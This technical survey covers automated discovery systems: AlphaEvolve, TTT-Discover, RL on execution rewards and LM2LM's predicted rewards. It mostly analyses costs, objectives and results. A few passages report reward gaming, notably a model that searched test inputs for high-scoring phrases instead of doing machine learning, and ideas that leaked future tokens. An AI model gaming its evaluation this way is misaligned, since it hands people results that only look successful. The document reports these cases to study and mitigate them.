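AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

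### Why the kernel could save at most about 5%

The two kernel figures together show how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. If its share was $f$ and it became 1.23 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053$$

So the kernel took about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. If "23% faster" means the kernel takes 23% less time, its share is 4.3%. The published 1% saving is presumably rounded, so the true share could be between about 2% and 8%.

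Each further 23% speedup of the same kernel would also save less time than the last. The second would save only 0.8% of the original training time, because the kernel would already be running faster. Larger savings would have to come from many parts of the training system at once. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that an improvement takes months to benefit the next version of AlphaEvolve.

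### What people still supplied

In all four engineering projects, people chose the problem, built the evaluator and decided whether to deploy the result. In mathematics, Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the initial program.

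It's unclear how much work it takes to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said that most of the mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts working over many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Many of the requirements became clear only after the experts saw the first results.

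Evaluators can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one mathematical inequality had several typos, which changed the problem.

### Ernest Davis's criticisms and the replies

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the system soon after its release, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025). He was impressed by the range of problems it addressed, the gains in Google's own systems and the drop in samples needed, from millions to thousands. He doubted that the mathematical results were important and criticized the publicity. Several of his objections now have at least a partial answer.

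- **Matrix multiplication.** AlphaEvolve's 48-step method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculated that the method could need up to 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a separate paper has since confirmed a 48-step algorithm with rational coefficients, which avoids this problem. The saving is still only one multiplication in 49, or 2%.
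- **Interest to mathematicians.** Davis had not seen experts get excited about the results. In 2026 Tao said that tools like AlphaEvolve let mathematicians quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find. He was praising its usefulness in research, not any of the 2025 records.
- **Missing information.** Google had described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record, and had not disclosed how much human time, computing and trial and error the results took. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) later covered 67 problems, including some on which AlphaEvolve only matched the best known solution. Novikov and colleagues don't give the number of failed searches behind the engineering results, so nobody outside Google can work out what the 1% saving cost.
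- **Use outside mathematics.** Davis saw "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that AlphaEvolve would help other sciences. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that it had improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It had also raised the share of power grid problems for which another model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

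Davis also called the range of suitable problems remarkably narrow. The newer examples are more varied, but a program can score all of them. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that it had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the chip. That is a more substantial contribution than removing unnecessary bits, as it did in 2025. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage by 20%.

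Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. Klarna's training code presumably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, so the gain would probably be smaller on code that experts have already tuned. Customers still write the evaluator. The software company JetBrains, which used AlphaEvolve to speed up its programming tools, says its engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

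Neither publication updates the 1% figure for Gemini's training time. They show that Google now routinely uses AlphaEvolve on more parts of its computing systems, but not how much faster Google trains its models as a result.

Google's newest work on algorithm discovery, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), used teams of Gemini 4 agents to improve quantum algorithms and checked the solutions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents reduced the computing resources needed for one fusion energy simulation by a factor of 11.8. Because a proof covers every input, this kind of evaluator is much harder to cheat than a kernel test. But it requires a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, which is available for a circuit but not for a goal such as "trains a better model".

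### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's search leaves the language models' weights unchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover ("TTT" stands for test-time training) instead trains the model during the search, on its own attempts at a single problem. The goal is one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the average attempt is poor or the trained model is useless for anything else.

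Standard RL raises the average reward, which can favour safe, decent solutions over risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover gives the best attempts much more weight. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the advantage of an attempt with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta r_1}, \dots, e^{\beta r_G})} - 1$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours the top attempts more strongly. Given four kernels with rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8, GRPO reinforces the two fastest. With $\beta = 2$, the new formula gives advantages of −0.93, −0.47, −0.21 and 1.61, so only the fastest kernel becomes more likely. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ during the run, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves too little signal later, when improvements are small.

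The system also chooses which earlier solution to build on. It favours solutions whose best descendant scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A run consists of 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared versions of the system on a kernel from a GPU MODE contest, using gpt-oss-120b and the same number of attempts for each version:

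| Method | Best running time on an H100 (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Best human kernel | 1,371 |
| Same search, trained to raise the average reward | 1,986 |
| Same search, weights fixed | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's training, but starting from scratch each time | 5,274 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

Training made the final kernel 1.7 times as fast as the one from the fixed-weight search, but only with the new formula. Training for the average reward gained less than 4%. Building on earlier solutions mattered even more, since training achieved almost nothing without it. These are single best results with no measure of variation between runs, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

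The best kernels fused the smaller operations and left the large matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. They contained no radically new idea, and the contest's organizers said that the best human entries used a similar strategy but executed it less well. The organizers also warned that storing intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, which the contest allowed, could cause numerical problems in a full model.

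TTT-Discover also lowered the bound on the Erdős problem to 0.380876 and would have won two past programming contests. However, its bound on one inequality was slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's, and it did no better than the top human entry on a second kernel task. TTT-Discover also used a newer language model than the one behind AlphaEvolve's 2025 records, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of training. The fixed-weight search in the table is the better comparison for that.

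Wang and colleagues' system, ThetaEvolve, uses ordinary GRPO and smaller models. As with TTT-Discover, the results depended on letting the model build on earlier programs. When every attempt began from the initial program, RL did worse than a search with fixed weights. The benefit of training also varied with the model and the task. One task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. On this task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's best result rose from 2.25 without training to 2.52 with it, even though the untrained search ran for three times as many steps. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.63598 with or without training, which left almost no room for training to improve the result.

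ThetaEvolve set a record on another problem by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution and adjusting it slightly. When it started from a random solution, it beat the best human result but not AlphaEvolve's.

Updating the weights throughout a search takes a lot of compute, and several research groups published alternatives in October 2026. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged, and trains another model to design the prompts and code around it. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that uses no training and instead keeps a written memory of what earlier attempts revealed. The paper presents this as more efficient than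 updating the weights.

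## Training a model on the results of its own experiments

TTT-Discover trains a model on its attempts at a kernel or a mathematical problem, and a program can score them directly. A research idea takes more work to score, because somebody has to implement it, run the experiment and measure the result. A reward obtained this way is an *execution reward*. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated these steps and used the reward in both an evolutionary search and RL. The search found much better training methods than the ones it started from. RL improved the average idea but not the best one.

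### From an idea to a score

The system takes a batch of ideas in plain language and returns a benchmark score for each. A language model reads an idea and the starting code, then writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version can't be applied to the starting code, the model can revise it up to twice. The first version that can be applied goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs, and a worker program runs the experiment.

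The pre-training task uses the 124-million-parameter model and text of the NanoGPT speedrun. Si and colleagues fixed each experiment's training time at 25 minutes and used the reciprocal of the validation loss as the reward. In early trials, several ideas changed the attention mechanism in a way that leaked future tokens, so they made the model predict one token at a time in the final validation.

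In the post-training task, the ideas had to improve how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, was trained on mathematics problems. The starting code used GRPO. The score was the highest validation accuracy reached within a fixed training time.

On the pre-training task, more than 90% of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, ran and produced a valid result. An idea's score also depends on which model writes the code. On the post-training task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. Some ideas closely resembled research papers from the previous three months. One of these, a bonus for varied answers, scored 19.2% in one version, far below the starting code. Another, which mixed in nearby tokens before each attention layer, never ran. Since both resembled published methods, these failures may be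 due to the implementation rather than the idea.

### What the search found

The search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pre-training and 50 for post-training. After the first round, half of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting code, and the other half had to differ from everything tried so far. The share of combinations grew in later rounds.

| Task | Starting code | Best from search | Best human result |
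|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to a loss of 3.28) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human result for post-training came from a Stanford graduate course that had set the same task as an assignment. The search's lead of 0.6 points could be luck, since the search picked the best of 500 ideas by the same validation accuracy. On pre-training, the search did far worse than people. It made training 1.8 times as fast, while the speedrun record of December 2025 was 17 times as fast as the starting code. Many contestants had worked for a year and a half to reach that record.

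Only Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Opus reached its lowest pre-training loss in the ninth round by combining architecture changes, new settings and an average of the weights from different points in training. Sonnet reached its 69.4% in the second round, after it found that a simpler form of RL without clipping worked better than GRPO in this setup, and it reused that finding in every later round.

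A language model sorted the ideas into hyperparameter changes, which need only the options already in the code, and algorithmic ideas, which need new code. On post-training, hyperparameter changes made up 41% of Sonnet's ideas and 5% or less of the other two models'. Sonnet's winning idea counted as a hyperparameter change, apparently because the starting code already offered the simpler form of RL as an option. The pre-training results, where a lower loss is better and the starting code scored 3.255, were as follows:

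| Model | Share of hyperparameter ideas | Their average loss | Their best loss | Average loss of algorithmic ideas | Best loss of algorithmic ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, algorithmic ideas did worse on average than hyperparameter changes, but the best algorithmic idea matched or beat the best hyperparameter change every time. A search can ignore the bad ideas and build on the best, while standard RL learns from all of them.

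### Reinforcement learning on execution rewards

Si and colleagues used GRPO, an RL algorithm, to train the open model Qwen3-30B. The model saw the same prompt at every step and proposed a group of 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so a pre-training group occupied 1,024 GPUs at once. An idea that failed to run got a reward of 0.

On the post-training task, the average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 steps. Failures counted as zero, so even the later average is below the 48.0% that the unchanged code scored. On the pre-training task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps. The best reward in each group fluctuated on both tasks without a clear upward trend.

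The pre-training reward explains much of this. An idea that fails to run gets 0, one that leaves the loss at 3.255 gets 1/3.255, or 0.307, and the best idea from the whole evolutionary search would get 0.318. Most of the reward therefore comes from proposing an idea that runs, and matching the search's best idea would add only 0.011. The model could have achieved the whole rise in average reward without improving on the starting code, if the share of its ideas that ran had gone from 63% to 80%.

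The model settled on ideas that were easy to implement. At the start, 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas either replaced one standard normalization method with another or averaged the model's weights over training. By the end, 119 did.

The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, whereas RL on mathematics usually makes reasoning longer. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which were harder to implement, so the model received higher rewards when it reasoned less.

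### Mean and maximum reward

Suppose a model can propose safe ideas, which always give an accuracy of 50%, or bold ones, which fail 19 times out of 20 and otherwise give 70%. Counting failures as 0%, a bold idea therefore averages 3.5%. The table shows how a group of 100 ideas changes as training shifts the model towards safe ones.

| Safe ideas | Bold ideas | Average accuracy | Chance that the best idea reaches 70% |
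|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 26.8% | 92% |
| 80 | 20 | 40.7% | 64% |
| 98 | 2 | 49.1% | 10% |

In the first two rows, the best idea will most likely score 70%, even though the average rises by half from the first to the second. In the last row, the average is at its highest, but the model has almost stopped making discoveries. GRPO pushes the model toward the last row. In the first group, a successful bold idea scores 43 points above the mean, but there are 19 failures for every success, each 27 points below the mean, so the update makes bold ideas less likely overall.

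For a chatbot, the average quality of its answers is a sensible target because each user usually gets one answer. A research team can throw away 99 failed ideas and keep the one that works, so it cares about the best result. The average still matters to the team's budget, since every failed experiment uses compute.

One remedy is to change what the training maximizes. TTT-Discover gives high rewards extra weight, and *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes its objective, for attempts from a given starting point, as

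$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. With $\beta$ near zero this is the average reward, and with a very large $\beta$ it approaches the maximum. In the example, with accuracies written as fractions, a safe idea is worth 0.50 at any $\beta$. A bold idea is worth 0.035 when $\beta$ is near zero, 0.40 when $\beta$ is 10 and 0.55 when $\beta$ is 20. Training therefore starts to favour bold ideas once $\beta$ exceeds about 15. TTT-Discover chooses $\beta$ automatically, so that the weights are as uneven as if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

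*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a related objective for programming tasks, which maximizes the highest reward in a set of $k$ attempts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' kernel results suggest that favouring the top attempts can work, but scoring a kernel takes far less compute than scoring a training run. Noise is also a bigger problem when training favours the maximum, because the highest of 128 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

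### Keeping the ideas varied

Si and colleagues tried three remedies of their own on the post-training task. Adding earlier ideas and results to the prompt brought no clear gain. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating words from the previous step's ideas kept the wording varied, and the reward rose about as much as without the penalty. The team stopped all three runs early, so these are weak tests.

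The last remedy may have failed because it measured variety in words. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems, with a reward from a second model that predicted whether an idea would work. During RL, the model described the same few methods in different words. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while those of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18% to 29%.

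A more accurate reward made the loss of variety worse. As the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49% to 59% and then 63%. This fits the collapse in Si and colleagues' runs, where the rewards came from real experiments.

Zou and colleagues' remedy labels each idea with its family and corrects its reward:

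$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \beta\, s(G)\, \varphi(c_i)$$

Here $s(G)$ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, and $\varphi(c_i)$ measures how far the idea family's usual reward is above or below the average family's. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. A family that usually scores well loses some of its advantage, but the best idea from each family keeps its full reward.

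They tested the remedy by implementing ideas in one of Alibaba's recommender systems. The success rate rose from 68% to 69% with one idea and from 79% to 83% with three. We would expect a larger gain with three ideas if the ideas had become more varied, but both differences are small.

Collapse can also happen in loops that edit code and score it by running it, according to *Beneath the Diff* (2026). It may do little harm if it comes late. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracked ten teams of AI agents, each looking for ways to fix a different kind of bad behaviour in models. Most teams settled on one family of methods part-way through, but by then they had made about four-fifths of their total improvement.

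### Experiments of different lengths

Si and colleagues could give every experiment the same training time, but in most machine learning work, run times range from a second to hours. Waiting for the slowest script before updating the model leaves most of the hardware idle, while updating whenever a result arrives gives fast scripts more influence. If a model is equally likely to write a one-minute script and a ten-minute script, the fast one produces ten times as many results, and therefore updates, in a given period.

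Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this on MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle data science contests. On a text classification task, their model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored better. They cancelled the bias by multiplying each update by the script's running time. The model then found slower methods that scored better, though its scripts still tended to get faster over time.

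*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes a method that deliberately favours fast experiments, but only when they are worth it. It maximizes reward per unit of time by charging each experiment for the time it takes:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\delta$ the running time and $\hat{\rho}$ the price of time. The right price is the highest reward per unit of time that the model could achieve, which nobody knows in advance. The method therefore estimates the price from past attempts and updates it as the model improves.

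Four options from the method's simulated tests show how this works:

| Option | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time | Reward after charge, price 0 | Price 0.30 | Price 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.525 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.075 |

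With no time penalty, C has the highest value. C's reward is 0.30 per unit of time, so the penalty becomes 0.30, and B then has the highest value. Raising the penalty to B's rate of 0.475 gives A the highest value. At A's rate of 0.50, every other option has a negative value, so the penalty stops changing. The method therefore selects A, which is neither the fastest option nor the one with the highest reward.

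A script that crashes at once would incur almost no time penalty and could score better than a genuine attempt. The method therefore treats every failure as if it had used the full time limit and adds a penalty of 10.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 22 MLE-Bench tasks. Within the same time budget, the new method scored 19.2% better on average than ordinary RL, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, ordinary RL produced a script that took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the new method produced one that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

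On a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with eight A100s, an older type of GPU, the small model only described changes, and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote the code. The search started from past human records. The new method ended 85.7% further below the target loss of 3.28 than ordinary RL did, but this is a percentage of a small margin. If ordinary RL had reached 3.273, for example, the new method would have reached 3.267. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because it measures the loss achieved within a time budget, while ordinary RL was rewarded mainly for reaching the target quickly.

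Reward per unit of time is still an average, so the method still doesn't account for the maximum. Option C has by far the highest reward, and a team looking for a single outstanding result might want to run it despite the time it takes.

### What carries over to new tasks

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model for each of 12 tasks. The trained copies beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 that used a standard search program, by an average of 22%. That lead is partly due to the setup, because the reward was the score on the test data and the reported result is the best of 128 scripts on the same data. On one task, the model wrote code that searched the test inputs for phrases likely to score well instead of using machine learning. They did not test whether training on one task helps with another.

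*ML-Agent* (2025) reports mixed results on whether an agent's training carries over to new tasks. On three tasks from its training set, the trained agent's average gains ranged from 7% to 34%. On nine new tasks, they ranged from almost nothing to 52%, with a median of about 2%. When the researchers trained the agent without requiring it to reason before acting, the median gain on new tasks was below 1%.

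A broader set of training tasks should help, but running thousands of full Kaggle experiments is slow. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the experiments smaller by using language models to turn 60 real contests into 848 artificial ones, each with 50 to 200 data points that follow a hidden rule. A contest about recognizing animals might become one about grading road damage. The average running time of a script fell from 196 to 14 seconds. A valid submission earns a reward of 0.3, and the reward steps up at thresholds that correspond to the median contestant and to each medal.

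Zhou and colleagues then tested three models on 22 real contests that they had not used to make the training tasks. After training, the number of medals rose from three to five for the 8-billion-parameter model, from four to five for the 14-billion one and from three to six for the 30-billion one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won seven. Training on tiny artificial datasets therefore improved results on real ones, although a difference of one or two medals could be due to chance.

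The gains depended partly on the scaffold, the software that manages an agent's tools and attempts. The 30-billion-parameter model's medals rose from four to six with AIRA, a scaffold it had not used in training, but stayed at three with another scaffold, AIDE. Imitation generalized less well. A version of the same model trained on Claude's solutions submitted valid answers on only 18% of tasks in a second benchmark with a new scaffold, compared with 71% before any training and 84% after RL.

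These agents learned to build working solutions to data science contests, and much of that skill applies to any contest. Better research ideas may transfer less easily. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RL raised the predicted quality of ideas on the training task but slightly lowered it on other tasks. Si and colleagues used a single prompt per task and did not test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other datasets.

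## Replacing most experiments with predicted results

Si and colleagues ran a real experiment to score each idea. A *research world model* predicts an experiment's result without running it, usually with the help of past results, and could replace most of these experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to train a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Its method, LM2LM, ran 200 real experiments and predicted the results of about 25,000 more.

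### What the experiments would have cost

Lin and colleagues estimate the cost of a typical RL run with 100 updates. In each update, the model sees 32 research situations and writes eight proposals for each, for a total of 25,600 proposals over the run. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200 GPU. Testing every proposal on such a model would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

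Most of the team's experiments were smaller than that. The 200 real ones took 2,758 GPU-hours in total, an average of about 14 each. At that rate, 25,600 experiments would cost about $5 million, which is still a lot to spend on training one 27-billion-parameter model.

LM2LM cost $56,100. About $39,200 of that went to real experiments, $16,100 to RL and less than $900 to predictions. A real experiment cost almost $200 on average, and a prediction cost 3 or 4 cents.

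### How LM2LM works

Each task is to lower the validation loss of a small language model by changing its training recipe. The model's size, its training data and the length of training are fixed, but the architecture, the training objective and the optimizer can change.

1. The *proposer*, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, receives a description of the task and up to eight earlier experiments with their results. It writes eight proposals.
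2. The *builder*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, turns a proposal into settings or code. It has to build exactly what the proposal specifies and decline if it would have to guess.
3. The research world model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the proposal together with the records of real experiments, 100 of them at first. It predicts the gain, meaning how far the loss will fall below that of the unchanged recipe.
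4. A program turns the predicted gain into a reward, and RL updates the proposer.
5. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the team pauses the training and runs real experiments on 31 to 38 of the proposals with the highest predicted gains. The results go into the records that GPT-6 Sol reads.

Only the proposer's weights change. The predictor gets better because its prompt contains more results.

The reward for a valid proposal is

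$$R = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat{g}}{\tau},\, -6,\, 6\right) + b$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the predicted gain. The scale $\tau$ is either the variation in loss between random seeds or the spread of the predicted gains on that task, whichever is larger. Dividing by it stops tasks with large gains from dominating the training. Clipping limits the effect of extreme predictions, which are often mistakes.

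The bonus $b$ favours approaches that are rare within the group. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.005 and a group has four proposals, three of which change the learning-rate schedule:

| Proposal | Predicted gain | Gain divided by $\tau$ | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learning-rate schedule | 0.010 | 2.0 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| B: learning-rate schedule | 0.008 | 1.6 | −0.05 | 1.55 |
| C: learning-rate schedule | 0.006 | 1.2 | −0.05 | 1.15 |
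| D: attention | 0.008 | 1.6 | +0.15 | 1.75 |

B and D have the same predicted gain, but D scores higher because it gets a bonus for being the only proposal to change attention. The bonus is too small to lift D above A. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment scores below every valid one, and a proposal that the builder can't implement gets −6.

The RL algorithm is a variant of GRPO that, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. LM2LM gives the proposer more situations to practise on by adding the proposer's own ideas to the histories it sees, with predicted results in place of measured ones. The final tests used only real histories.

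### Results on held-out tasks

The tasks came from eight model families. Four are autoregressive, writing one token after another, and four are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order. LM2LM trained on 40 tasks, and the team tested it on ten others that differed in model size or training length. The team created 78 research situations from those ten tasks. Each system wrote four proposals per situation, and the team ran a real experiment for every valid proposal.

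The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Best of four | Share that raised the loss | Diffusion: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70% | −4.18 |
| The same with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 41% | 4.03 |
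| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 53% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 30% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39% | 7.10 |

On the autoregressive tasks, an average proposal from the trained model lowered the loss by 0.017 bits per byte, or 1.28%. Qwen3.8-27B was well behind GPT-6 Sol before training and well ahead after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 300 records lowered the average gain to −12.19, and fine-tuning on only the successful proposals lowered it to −22.95.

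The autoregressive average depends heavily on the Qwen3 model family, which accounts for 12 of the 60 situations and 79% of the total gain. Without Qwen3, the trained model averages 4.42 and GPT-6 Sol averages 3.09. On NanoChat, the trained model's average proposal made the loss slightly worse, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in all 17 situations.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version without any Qwen3 tasks or records and tested it on Qwen3. It averaged 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. This is the best evidence that the training carries over to new models, but it comes from only 12 situations, and the trained model was ahead in about 62% of them. Qwen3 was also only partly new, because it shared its training data and evaluation with OLMo-3, one of the families used in training.

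An obvious comparison is missing, in which GPT-6 Sol would write many proposals, predict the gain of each and submit the best four. At a few cents per prediction, this would be cheap and would show how much of the improvement requires training a proposer.

### How a predicted reward goes wrong

A predictor that is accurate on past experiments can become inaccurate during RL. If it overrates some kind of change, RL trains the proposer to suggest changes of that kind more often, so a growing share of the proposals are ones the predictor predicts least accurately.

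To measure this, Lin and colleagues trained a version whose predictor kept its original 100 records. They checked how often the predictor correctly ranked two proposals for the same situation, where guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, so by then RL was rewarding the worse proposal more often. With fresh experiments, accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69. The two versions had learned to write different proposals, so the team also scored one set of proposals with both sets of records. At step 128, accuracy was 0.44 with the old records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

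This happened with a change to the number of tokens processed per optimizer update in NanoChat's recipe. The original records contained no example of this change. The predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. Without fresh experiments, the change's share of the NanoChat proposals rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the corrected version, the first round of real experiments included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and the change's share of proposals fell to 8%.

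The choice of experiments also matters. When the team ran randomly chosen proposals at each pause instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain on autoregressive tasks fell from 17.06 to 10.84. One of the random experiments replaced local attention in an OLMo-3 model with another operation, and the loss happened to improve by 1.43%. Because the predictor had so few records, this one misleading result led it to reward the change, which later made up 53% of the proposals on held-out OLMo-3 tasks and made those models worse on average.

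When the team instead added 100 random records before training and none afterwards, the average gain was 14.76. A fixed set of 200 records was therefore enough to get most of the gain by step 96, although the predictor would probably have become less accurate if training had continued.

A different correction appears in Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. They trained agents on Kaggle-style tasks and ran real experiments for about 10% of the groups. From these they fitted a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and they gave the real results more weight when the predictions were poor. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter agent on tasks it had not trained on:

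| Source of the reward | GPU-hours | Average leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real experiments only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions corrected with some real experiments | 349 | 21.6 |

The saving in compute is clear, but the higher score is harder to explain. Under the paper's theory, corrected training should approach the result of training on real rewards, not beat it. The fitted curve also never slopes downward, so it can't reverse the order of two proposals. If a predictor ranks proposals worse than chance, the curve can flatten the predictions until they have no effect. Correcting the order requires new information, some of which comes from LM2LM's added records.

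### How well models predict experiments

LM2LM relies on the finding that past results make a language model much better at predicting new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested this on 2,653 experiments that had taken 171,862 H100-hours. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and real gains, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if there is no relation. With Claude Opus 5 as the predictor, the correlation averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from the same research setting. On a different group of tasks, the correlation rose from 0.63 without past results to 0.73 with results only from other settings, which used different models.

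On one of these tasks, access to past results mattered more than the choice of model. The correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without past results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

A predictor also has to interpret the records. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte, because most similar changes on record had helped in other model families. The variant actually worsened the result by 0.036, because NanoChat already used Muon. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035.

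Better predictions also led to better choices of experiments. On one task, Wang and colleagues had each method choose three of 16 candidates. The best of three random choices fell short of the best candidate by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. The best of Opus 5's three fell short by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with them. Both of Opus 5's figures are smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, about 0.0054, so the candidate that looked best may not have been the best. Predicting all 16 results cost about $6.30, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

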